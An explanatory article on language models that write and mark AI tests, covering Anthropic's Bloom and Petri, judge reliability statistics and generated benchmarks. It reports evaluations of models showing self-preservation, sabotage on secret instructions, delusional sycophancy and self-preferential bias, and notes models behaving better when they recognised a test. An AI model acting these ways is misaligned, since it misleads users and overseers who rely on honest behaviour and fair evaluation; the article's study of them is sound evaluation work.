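# Using a frontier model to write and mark AI tests: reliability, self-preference and the cost of replacing it

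## What happens when one model writes a test and marks it?

Testing a language model requires questions or situations to put to it and a way to mark its responses. For a long time people wrote the questions, and either people or a simple program with an answer key marked the answers. Since about 2022, evaluators (the companies, institutes and academics who test AI systems) have given more and more of both jobs to language models, often to the same one. It is usually a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at the time, and usually one of the most expensive to run.

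A *question generator* is a language model that writes the test questions or scenarios, sometimes with the reference answers. A *judge* is a language model that scores, ranks or compares other models' answers. An evaluator can use different models for these roles. When one model does both, its weaknesses can affect the test twice, because it may never write questions about some kinds of failure and may not recognise others when it marks the answers. The judge may also favour its own answers or those of a related model from the same developer, which researchers call self-preference.

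### Four ways of marking

Suppose the question is how fast a train travels on average if it covers 180 km in two and a half hours, with working.

- Pairwise: the judge reads two models' answers and picks the better one, say the one with the clearer working.
- Pointwise: the judge reads one answer by itself and gives it 8 out of 10.
- Rubric-based: the judge goes down a written list of criteria, with a point for the number, a point for the unit and a point for showing the division.
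- Reference-based: the judge has the correct answer, 72 km/h, in its prompt and checks the model's answer against it.

These methods can be combined, but each has a drawback. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models, so sixteen models make 120 pairs. Scoring each answer on its own avoids this, but it can miss small differences, and the scores are likely to shift when the judge changes. Giving the judge a reference answer helps a good deal where a correct answer exists. In a small trial on ten maths questions, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, marked a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 cases. With a reference solution in the prompt, the count fell to 3. On at least one of the problems, GPT-4 accepted wrong working even though it could find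 the answer when asked separately.

### Where the two roles came from

Two early projects each automated half of the work. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), the origin of model-written tests, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write large sets of questions, mostly yes-or-no or multiple-choice ones that needed no judge. Using a model as the judge became standard with MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. People wrote its 80 open-ended, two-turn questions, and GPT-4 marked the answers. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

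Researchers automated the marking because human evaluation is, as Zheng and colleagues put it, "exceptionally slow and costly", and no simple program can mark a travel blog post. They automated the question writing mainly because tests go out of date quickly. When Anthropic released the tool described below, it argued that tests take a long time to write, and that their questions then leak into the training data of new models, or the models improve so much that the test no longer measures what it was meant to. A generator can write fresh questions whenever that happens.

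### Bloom, step by step

Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool from December 2025, both writes and marks tests. It measures how often a model shows a given behaviour, such as flattery or resistance to shutdown. The user starts it with a "seed", a configuration file that describes the behaviour, sets the models and options, and can include example conversations. The tool then runs through four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Each stage can be illustrated with "delusional sycophancy", one of the behaviours the paper tests, in which an AI system goes along with a user's delusions and makes them worse.

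1. *Understanding.* A model reads the description and any examples, and writes a fuller account of the behaviour: how it comes about, why it matters, what happened in the examples. The later stages work from this account.
2. *Ideation.* A model invents the scenarios. One might involve a user who believes in a telepathic bond with a pet. Each scenario specifies the situation, the user, the standing instructions for the model under test (its "system prompt") and what the behaviour might look like if it appeared.
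3. *Rollout.* A model acts the scenario out. It writes the system prompt and the first message, then plays the user, turn after turn, and makes up the results of any software tools that the tested model calls. It stops at a set number of turns, or earlier if the behaviour has appeared.
4. *Judgment.* A judge reads the transcript and scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the behaviour was present. It can also score side qualities such as realism. A "meta-judge" then writes a report on the whole batch.

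The marking is pointwise, and no stage uses a gold label (a verdict taken as correct, from human experts or from a check such as running code). Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using Bloom for questions such as whether code works or a proof is right, since the judge may not be able to tell.

For the results Anthropic published with the tool, one of its own models, Claude Opus 4.1, ran every stage. The tests covered four behaviours: delusional sycophancy, sabotage on secret instructions during a long task, self-preservation, and self-preferential bias, in which a model favours itself when it should judge neutrally. Sixteen models from several developers took them. The team generated three suites of 100 rollouts for every pairing of model and behaviour. That makes 19,200 conversations, enough for the evaluator's price to matter. The main measure is the *elicitation rate*,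 the share of rollouts that score 7 or higher, and a lower rate is better. The team says the four tests took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate.

### Two checks on the evaluator

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's figures on models whose behaviour they knew, because nobody knows the true rate of sycophancy in a given model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 a hidden system prompt that produced one of ten quirks, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects. They ran 50 rollouts on the altered model and 50 on the plain one, and withheld the hidden prompt from both the rollout model and the judge. Bloom separated the altered model from the plain one for nine of the ten quirks. For the defence of objects, the elicitation rate was near zero in the plain model and around 70% in the altered one. The exception was self-promotion, and when the team read those transcripts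 they found that the plain model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

This is decent evidence that Bloom detects the behaviour it is set to look for. It is not evidence that Bloom compares developers fairly, because every model in the experiment was a Claude model, and a judge that took two points off every Claude transcript might well have passed.

The second check set the judge against people. The team labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 candidate judges score the same ones. They compared the results by *rank correlation*. To compute it, one lines up the transcripts by the human scores, lines them up again by the judge's scores, and asks how far each transcript has moved. If *d* is the difference between a transcript's two positions and *n* the number of transcripts, Spearman's version (without ties) is

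ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. If the judge swaps the last two of four transcripts, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

| Judge | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
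| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

These are six of the eleven models from Anthropic's announcement, and the last three are from OpenAI. With only forty transcripts, the 95% intervals are wide. By a standard approximation, they are about 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1, 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.17 to 0.69 for GPT-5. Opus 4.1's lead over GPT-5 is therefore probably real on this material, but its lead over Sonnet 4.5 may not be.

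The Claude models may lead because the judge's instructions were fitted to them. Gupta and colleagues had repeatedly rewritten the instructions after reading where the judge went wrong, and they say the failures they were fixing were those of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was therefore using instructions fitted to other models. The team also picked transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation because cases at opposite extremes are easy to rank.

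Rank correlation also doesn't measure leniency. A judge that adds two points to every score preserves the order, so it gets a perfect correlation of 1, but it would push many transcripts over a threshold of 7. The team checked for this by sorting scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most on low and high scores. They also had judges score the same transcripts five times. The Claude judges rarely changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal.

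These findings apply to particular judges, and Bloom's users can choose others. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of whether models absorb traits from characters in their training stories, ran its audits in Bloom with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was not among the eleven judges.

The choice of model affects how the questions are written and how the user is played, as well as how the answers are judged. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones, Grok 4 tended to write Democratic-charged ones, and Kimi K2 wrote more conservative-charged ones than the other models did. In the rollout stage, they kept the scenarios and the judge fixed and changed only the model that played the user. In one test, they compared an unaltered model with one altered to become more cheerful as the conversation went on. The two scored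 about one point apart on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points when other models did. Someone who saw only the GPT-5 run would have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

### The evaluator's family came out ahead

A Claude model wrote the scenarios, played the users and marked the transcripts, and the Claude models did best overall in the published results. Claude Opus 4.5 had an elicitation rate of 0.00 for both sycophancy and sabotage and 0.10 for self-preservation, while DeepSeek V3's rates ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the four behaviours.

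This result is suspicious, but it doesn't by itself show whether the judge is biased. Anthropic may train its models harder against these behaviours, or the judge may go easy on answers that resemble its own. The newer Claude models may also have behaved better because they recognised the test. They often remarked that they seemed to be in one, while Grok 4 was the only other model to do so regularly. Opus 4.1 gave itself one of the worst marks for self-preservation, 0.85, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.87, so it doesn't excuse itself entirely, but it could still have marked itself a little leniently.

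To tell these apart, evaluators have to rescore the same transcripts using models from other developers as judges. If Claude's lead shrinks under every outside judge, the original judge may have favoured Claude, and human labels on a sample can then show which judge was more accurate. The scenarios need a similar check, in which another developer's model writes them and acts them out.

Tests on other benchmarks show that replacing the judge can change the winner or barely affect the ranking, and the only way to find out which is to try it. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer help beyond what the user asked for, used GPT-5.4 as its judge, and GPT-5.5 came first. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 judged the same answers on a sample of 50 dialogues, both ranked Qwen3.5 first. On the narrower skill that the benchmark calls recovery, GPT-5.5 stayed first under all three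 judges. In *ReFigBench* (2026), where models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, replacing GPT-5.4 with a Qwen model as judge raised every average score by 6 to 14 points but barely changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.988). Only one pair of models changed places, and their scores were nearly tied.

The closest thing to an outside test of Bloom's own pattern is *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies. Petrova and Burden used Bloom's first two stages for part of a set of 904 scenarios, had people review everything a machine had written, and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Claude models again took the first two places among 24 models, with GPT-5.2 close behind. The judge's rank correlation with human raters was 0.75 on 50 scenarios, which is respectable given that 30 of them were deliberately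 borderline. The paper also reports negligible bias when Claude judges Claude. However, the judge and the human majority hardly ever agreed on which of the listed failures had occurred in a transcript, even where their scores were close.

Anthropic has since replaced the single evaluator with several in a sister tool, Petri, which looks for worrying behaviour across many areas, whereas Bloom measures one in depth. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 took turns playing the user, and judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, with little between them. This was closer than the result in Bloom, but the two tools test different scenarios and behaviours, so the difference can't be attributed to the mixed judges. Using several evaluators is still the better design, and Thoughtworks (2026),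 a technology consultancy, recommended something similar in its review of Bloom because a single evaluator may have blind spots and biases.

Later in 2026 Anthropic merged Bloom into Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that outsiders would see its results as neutral. No single model has replaced Opus 4.1. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the current version, the person running the test chooses one model to write the scenarios, another to play the user and a third to judge, and can edit the files between stages. But the model that writes the scenarios now also writes the judge's 1–10 rubric, so it influences the marking even when the judge comes from another developer. In the first example command that Meridian Labs gives new users, Claude models fill all three roles and the model under test is OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

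## How far can a model's verdicts be trusted?

A judge for a test like Bloom can be reliable in three senses. It may give the same verdict when it reads the same answer twice. It may give the verdict a person would have given. Or its verdicts may depend on what the test should measure, such as whether an answer is correct, rather than on things like the answer's length.

A judge can pass one of these checks and fail the others. A judge that always picked the first answer would repeat its verdicts perfectly, but they would carry no information about the answers. A judge could also agree with people and still be wrong, if a confident mistake had fooled both.

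### What 80% agreement amounts to

The best-known evidence is the 2023 MT-Bench finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, which is still cited as a general defence of model judges. The figure overstates their reliability because some agreement happens by chance and the calculation leaves out pairs of answers between which people saw no difference.

Suppose a person and a judge each look at 100 pairs of answers and decide whether A is better, B is better or they are tied. The numbers are invented.

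| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: A | 34 | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| Person: B | 5 | 34 | 1 | 40 |
| Person: tie | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 48 | 48 | 4 | 100 |

The person had a preference in 80 of the 100 pairs, and the judge shared it in 68 of those 80 (85%). Over all 100 pairs, including ties, they agreed on 70 (34 + 34 + 2).

To see how much of that is luck, imagine both of them choosing at random but at their usual rates. They would both say A in 0.40 × 0.48 = 19.2% of pairs, both say B in another 19.2%, and both call a tie in 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.8%, so they would agree 39.2% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

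κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.70 − 0.392) / (1 − 0.392) ≈ 0.51

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance explains less than half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.51, since kappa is 0.71 for the 80 pairs where the person had a preference. The rest comes from the ties, where the person saw no winner but the judge nearly always named one.

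On MT-Bench, humans agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with GPT-4, and correcting for chance would lower both figures. A kappa of 0.51 therefore doesn't mean the judge is worse than a second person.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Real judges look much like the invented one. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. The items were 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, labelled with human experts' preferences; 350 items from JudgeBench, labelled with the objectively correct answer; and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with one answer already marked as better.

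On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points below its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with raw agreement of 0.849. Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap to chance, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels, but 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out the human ties, while kappa covers all three labels, so disagreement over ties probably accounts for much of the gap, as in the table above. Disagreeing over a tie is a less serious error than picking the wrong winner. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was only about 10 points, and chance does explain it.

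The choice of benchmark mattered more. Six of the 21 judges show the range:

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 | 0.932 |
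| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.125 | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 | 0.992 |

Llama 3.3 70B scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 as a judge on MT-Bench, but its kappa on JudgeBench is less than half of GPT-5.4's. It falls from 5th place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench (15 places by the paper's table of ranks, though the abstract gives the largest shift as 14), while Minimax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Some of this movement means little, because all 21 judges have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. Llama 3.3's fall is too large to explain this way. The model predicts what people like about as well as the leading judges do, but is poor at telling which answer is right. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rank in the top four on all three benchmarks.

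The last two columns show position bias and repeatability. The team showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would choose the first-placed answer half the time. Position bias is the distance from one half, so Qwen 3 8B's score of 0.192 means that one position won about 69% of the time. Repeatability is agreement between several runs on the same items, where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both used commercially as judges, were the two most repeatable judges in the study but had the worst position bias, so an evaluator who checked only repeatability would have chosen them.

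A model's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees two answers, and on average this effect is larger on harder material. Swapping the answers changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder. For GPT-4o mini, the share rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 4% to 2%. The usual remedy is to run every pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict reverses, which doubles the number of judge calls.

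How consistently a model repeats its verdicts depends on its settings. Norman and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found low agreement between runs of the same prompt, on tasks that included marking summaries and comparing conversations.

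The difference in length between two answers had almost no correlation with the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge), although earlier studies had found judges strongly drawn to longer answers. The team used one set of pairwise instructions throughout and warns against assuming the same result elsewhere. It also switched off or minimised the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models may judge better in normal use.

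### Changing the answer without changing its merit

Showing that length itself affects marks takes more than a correlation: someone has to rewrite the same answer at a different length and mark it again. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organisation RAND that does this. It starts from answers with known marks and makes two kinds of change. The first kind should not affect the mark: extra blank lines, stray spaces, indentation, a paraphrase, or a longer or shorter version with the same content. The second kind rewrites the answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric or earns the opposite label, which should reverse the mark. The tool also submits unchanged answers repeatedly.

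The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. Three of the four benchmarks consist of single pieces of text: FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens public safety or national security, HarmBench covers harmful content, and PERSUADE contains school essays graded from 1 to 6. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the expected mark, averaged over the four judges.

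| Change to the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, repeated | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter | 73% | – | 48% |
| Mark reversed | 50% | 63% | – |

These figures are coarse because some tests had only ten items, which meant a single verdict could move a judge's score by ten points. *Judge Reliability Harness* also describes its experiments as preliminary in its ICLR abstract.

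Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of layout affect judges' verdicts more than changes of wording. The HarmBench results support this, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did more harm. On PERSUADE, the judges missed the expected grade about as often on unchanged essays as on essays with altered spacing, so the spacing can hardly explain the errors.

The trouble with PERSUADE seems to be the six-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the unchanged essays in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between its grades and the expected ones, but it got most of the exact grades wrong and was off by 0.9 of a grade on average. Bloom's comparison of judges used rank correlation, which would not show these errors.

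The result for reversed answers on FORTRESS is more worrying. The judges gave the expected verdict half the time, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. Faulty rewriting may explain some of these failures. GPT-4o mini wrote the altered answers and also checked them when safety restrictions stopped Gemini 3 Pro from doing so, although people looked them over too.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, consists of records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks, some of them harmful. When the team planted violations in 16 of these records, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14, and Claude Opus 4.5, used in place of Sonnet, caught 11. When the team edited 16 records to satisfy the rubric, Gemini wrongly failed four and the other models one each. Because Opus missed more violations and Gemini raised more false alarms, the two could report quite different rates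 of bad behaviour for the same agent.

None of the four judges did well on every benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest, had the best average on FORTRESS and HarmBench and tied with GPT-4o for first place on AgentHarm. The samples were small, so these results are only a reason to include cheap models in a trial of judges.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measure how much of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts its rubric can explain. If two answers get the same score on every criterion but one clearly wins, something outside the rubric decided the verdict. They found that judges do depart from their own rubrics in this way, and argue that benchmarks without tight objectives and checkable tasks can produce high-confidence rankings that are largely noise.

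### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often check a judge against other judges. Agreement between them is hard to interpret, because it can mean that they all recognise a good answer or that they all make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are quite possible for models whose developers trained them on similar text with similar methods.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, distinguish these cases by comparing model judges with each other, people with each other, and judges with people on the same answers. Their clearest data come from 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five model judges (GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) rated every answer. The figures are correlations between pairs of raters.

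| What they rated | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other about as well as the people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% as well as two people did. The judges must have been agreeing partly about something that the people didn't care about, so their agreement with each other doesn't show that they could replace the people. Agreement between a judge and a person was 66% as high as between two people for hallucinations, meaning invented content, and 88% as high for task quality, the only rubric with requirements that a rater could verify in the answer.

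Adding judges helps only up to a point, because averaging cancels the errors that differ between judges but not the ones they share. To measure this, the team compared the ratings of a third person and of groups of judges with the average rating of two other people. The paper reports its results as angles, and the correlations given here are the cosines of those angles. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation with the two-person average was about 0.25 for a single judge, about 0.38 for five judges together and 0.43 for the third person. The team extrapolates that adding more judges of the same kind would raise the correlation to no more than about 0.40. For hallucinations, the estimated limit is 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the third person, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion. For task quality, two judges were enough to outperform the third person.

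These findings come from five judges and a single checkable rubric, and the gap varied by language, from wide in Bengali to almost absent in Telugu. The result was starker on a second benchmark, of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When choosing the better of two answers, judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.445 and with the human labels at 0.128. However, that benchmark had merged its annotators into one pool, so nobody can tell how well they agreed with each other, and noisy labels could explain part of the difference.

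The finding limits what an evaluator can learn by rescoring Bloom's transcripts with another developer's model. A second judge can expose errors that only the first judge makes, but if both make the same error, their agreement will look like confirmation, and only human labels can correct the error.

### Marking a question the judge cannot answer

Judges from different developers are especially likely to go wrong together on questions that are hard for all of them. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested judges on hard questions in *No Free Labels*. They gathered 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions: 40 from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, and 160 new ones on business and finance, each of which took experts about an hour to prepare. Three analysts marked every answer. Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each had already answered the same questions, so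 the team knew which ones each judge could answer correctly itself.

Each judge worked under three conditions: without a reference answer, with one that it had written itself, and with one from a human expert. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the analysts when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

| Questions | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
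| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Self-written references raise kappa from 0.47 to 0.64 overall (top row), but the other two rows show that the gain comes entirely from questions GPT-4o could already answer. On the rest, it compared other models' answers with its own wrong ones and did little better than chance. An overall average hides this whenever the judge can answer most of the questions.

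With a correct reference, the judge only has to decide whether two answers amount to the same thing, rather than solve the problem itself. Language models are good at this, unlike simpler methods. The best text-similarity measure, which picked the answer whose text most resembled the human reference, reached a kappa of 0.38, while the weakest model judge reached 0.50.

The reference must be right, however. MT-Bench came with reference answers by GPT-4 for its maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of the 40 wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero, when it is 3. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the team measured a kappa of 0.69 with references from human experts and 0.46 with none. Deliberately wrong references were much worse than none, with a kappa of 0.21. References that GPT-4o had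 written and people had checked gave 0.61, not significantly worse than the experts' own. So a person may only need to check each reference, which is much less work than writing it.

The paper's abstract also reports that a small judge with good references beats a large one with self-written references. That held when the judges marked one answer at a time, with a kappa of 0.63 for Qwen 2.5 7B using human references and 0.52 for GPT-4o using its own. When they chose between two answers, GPT-4o scored higher, 0.64 to 0.56.

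*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also found that its 11 judges marked much better on questions they could answer, but traced much of the difference to leniency. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, every judge's pass rate was 11 to 22 percentage points too high. A lenient judge marks well where most answers are right, and the questions a judge finds easy tend to be ones other models get right too. Once the team allowed for whether the marked answer was correct, the link between solving a question and marking it well was weak.

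This objection doesn't invalidate the GPT-4o results above, because every pair contained one right answer and one wrong one, so leniency could not have helped. It does suggest that the handicap is smaller than some comparisons based on marking one answer at a time imply. Lin and colleagues recommend giving the judge its own answer as a reference, which makes its marking depend more closely on its ability and makes good judges easier to pick. The bottom row of the GPT-4o table shows the drawback of this method on questions that the judge gets wrong.

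Newer models can answer many more questions. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, this made them better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at predicting what people like. Kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same three models scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. Tests of the newest models remain difficult to mark because evaluators deliberately fill them with questions that current models, including the judge, tend to get wrong.

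### Where judges do well and badly

Model judges are most reliable when the right answer has already been settled. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), a benchmark of questions about retail data, used Qwen3.6-Plus as its judge. Overall accuracy was 0.473 when marked by the judge and 0.468 when marked by a rule-based program, and the two differed by less than 0.01 for every type of answer. The judge also agreed very closely with human labels on a sample of 2,500 answers, which is important because matching averages could hide errors that cancel out. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents over long tasks, used a fairly small judge, Qwen3-32B. Its verdicts matched those of human labellers, who had reference answers to check against, on 92.67% of 300 answers. This is raw agreement, so kappa, which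 corrects for chance, would be lower.

Without a reference answer, a strong judge can still do well on maths, code and other questions with a definite answer, provided it could have solved them itself. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had kappas above 0.84 on JudgeBench. Cheaper models did much worse there, which an evaluator who had tested them only on MT-Bench would not have expected.

Model judges do worse when the mark is a matter of degree or taste. They can often rank essays correctly even when they get the grades wrong, which is good enough for ranking models but not for deciding how many pass a fixed threshold. On style and acceptability, particularly outside English, they agree with each other more than with the people they stand in for. They can also miss a single bad step in a long record of an agent's actions.

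## Are questions written by a model correct, varied and hard enough?

A correct reference answer makes a judge far more reliable, as GPT-4o's results with human references showed. But a model that writes a test usually writes the answer key too, and a mistake in the key penalises every model that answers correctly. Even with a perfect key, a generated test is of little use to an evaluator if its questions are too easy or too similar.

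### From a description to a finished test

A typical generator starts from a document or a description of what to test. It chooses attributes for each question, such as topic and difficulty, so that the model doesn't keep writing the same question. The model then writes the question and its answer, and a filter removes faulty or repeated items.

BenchMaker, which Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) present in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, needs only a description. By default GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, does all the work and produces multiple-choice questions:

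1. The model draws up a list of attributes, and the program gives each question a random combination of them.
2. The model writes the question, the reasoning, the options and the answer in turn, checking each part as it goes. If it finds an error, it starts again.
3. It then answers its own question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the two lines of reasoning and keeps the better one.
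4. The share of attempts that miss the key becomes the question's difficulty label. The program shows the model the hardest questions so far and asks for a harder one. To avoid near-copies, the model writes five candidates and the program keeps the one whose wording differs most from the examples.

Each question costs about half a cent and takes about 0.4 minutes.

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) starts from documents instead. One model summarises a document, and software cuts it into passages. Models from several developers then read the summary and one or more passages, and write questions, answers and supporting quotations. The software drops questions whose quotations don't closely match the passage. It also groups near-duplicate questions, keeps one from each group, and gives that one more weight if the group was large. The quotation check catches invented quotations,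 but an answer can be wrong even if its supporting quotation is genuine.

### What a matching ranking proves

The usual argument for a generated test is benchmark agreement, meaning how closely its ranking of models matches that of a trusted human-made test. Shashidhar and colleagues used YourBench to rebuild seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Each subject took under five minutes and cost under $2. Eight models took both versions, and their average scores ranked them in the same order (a rank correlation of 1.00).

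The averages below come from the paper's subject scores, because some of its printed averages don't match them.

| Model | Generated questions | Original MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.9% | 83.4% |
| Qwen1 72B | 69.6% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.3% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 74.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| Qwen1 7B | 59.9% | 62.0% |
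| Llama 2 7B | 42.8% | 50.0% |

The models in second, third and fourth place are nearly six points apart on the original questions but only about half a point apart on the generated ones. Each generated average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so another batch of questions could easily have put these models in a different order. The experiment shows that a very cheap test can separate a weak 2023 model from a much stronger 2024 one, but not that it can rank today's leading models, which are often only a few points apart.

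The matching order also hides large differences between subjects. Social science was Qwen2.5 72B's second-best subject on the original questions, at 91%, and its worst on the generated ones, at 52%. Across all 56 pairs of model and subject, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.38. Someone using the generated test to find a model's weak subjects would have got a very different answer than with the original questions.

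BenchMaker's scores for 12 models had a correlation of 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and the same caution applies. Yuan and colleagues give a way to check whether a gap between two models is large enough to trust. If their accuracies on *N* questions are *a* and *b*, with *a* the higher, then

*z* = (*a* − *b*)√*N* / √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)).

The chance that the higher-scoring model really is better is roughly Φ(*z*), the share of a normal distribution below *z*. The paper prints 1 − Φ(*z*), which is the chance that it is not better. With scores of 73% and 70% on 500 questions, *z* is 1.05 and the chance is about 85%. Reaching 95% would take about 1,200 questions. The calculation assumes that faulty questions lower both models' scores equally, which may not be true if one of them wrote the answer key.

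Agreement with a reference ranking of models also varies by subject. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had models write tests in computer science, maths, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Some tests reproduced the ranking well and others poorly.

A test isn't necessarily bad if its rankings agree poorly with another's. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues used software, with no model writing the questions, to turn new research papers into a test. The software shuffles the sentences of a passage, removes some of them, or asks which passage comes next. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Putting sentences in order and pleasing users are different skills, so there is no reason to expect a perfect match.

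### Wrong answers and unclear questions

Human-made tests contain many errors. In a summary of its study *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Stanford AI Lab reports flaws in up to 5% of the questions (88) in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. However, the study analysed 997 questions, and 88 would be nearly 9% of those.

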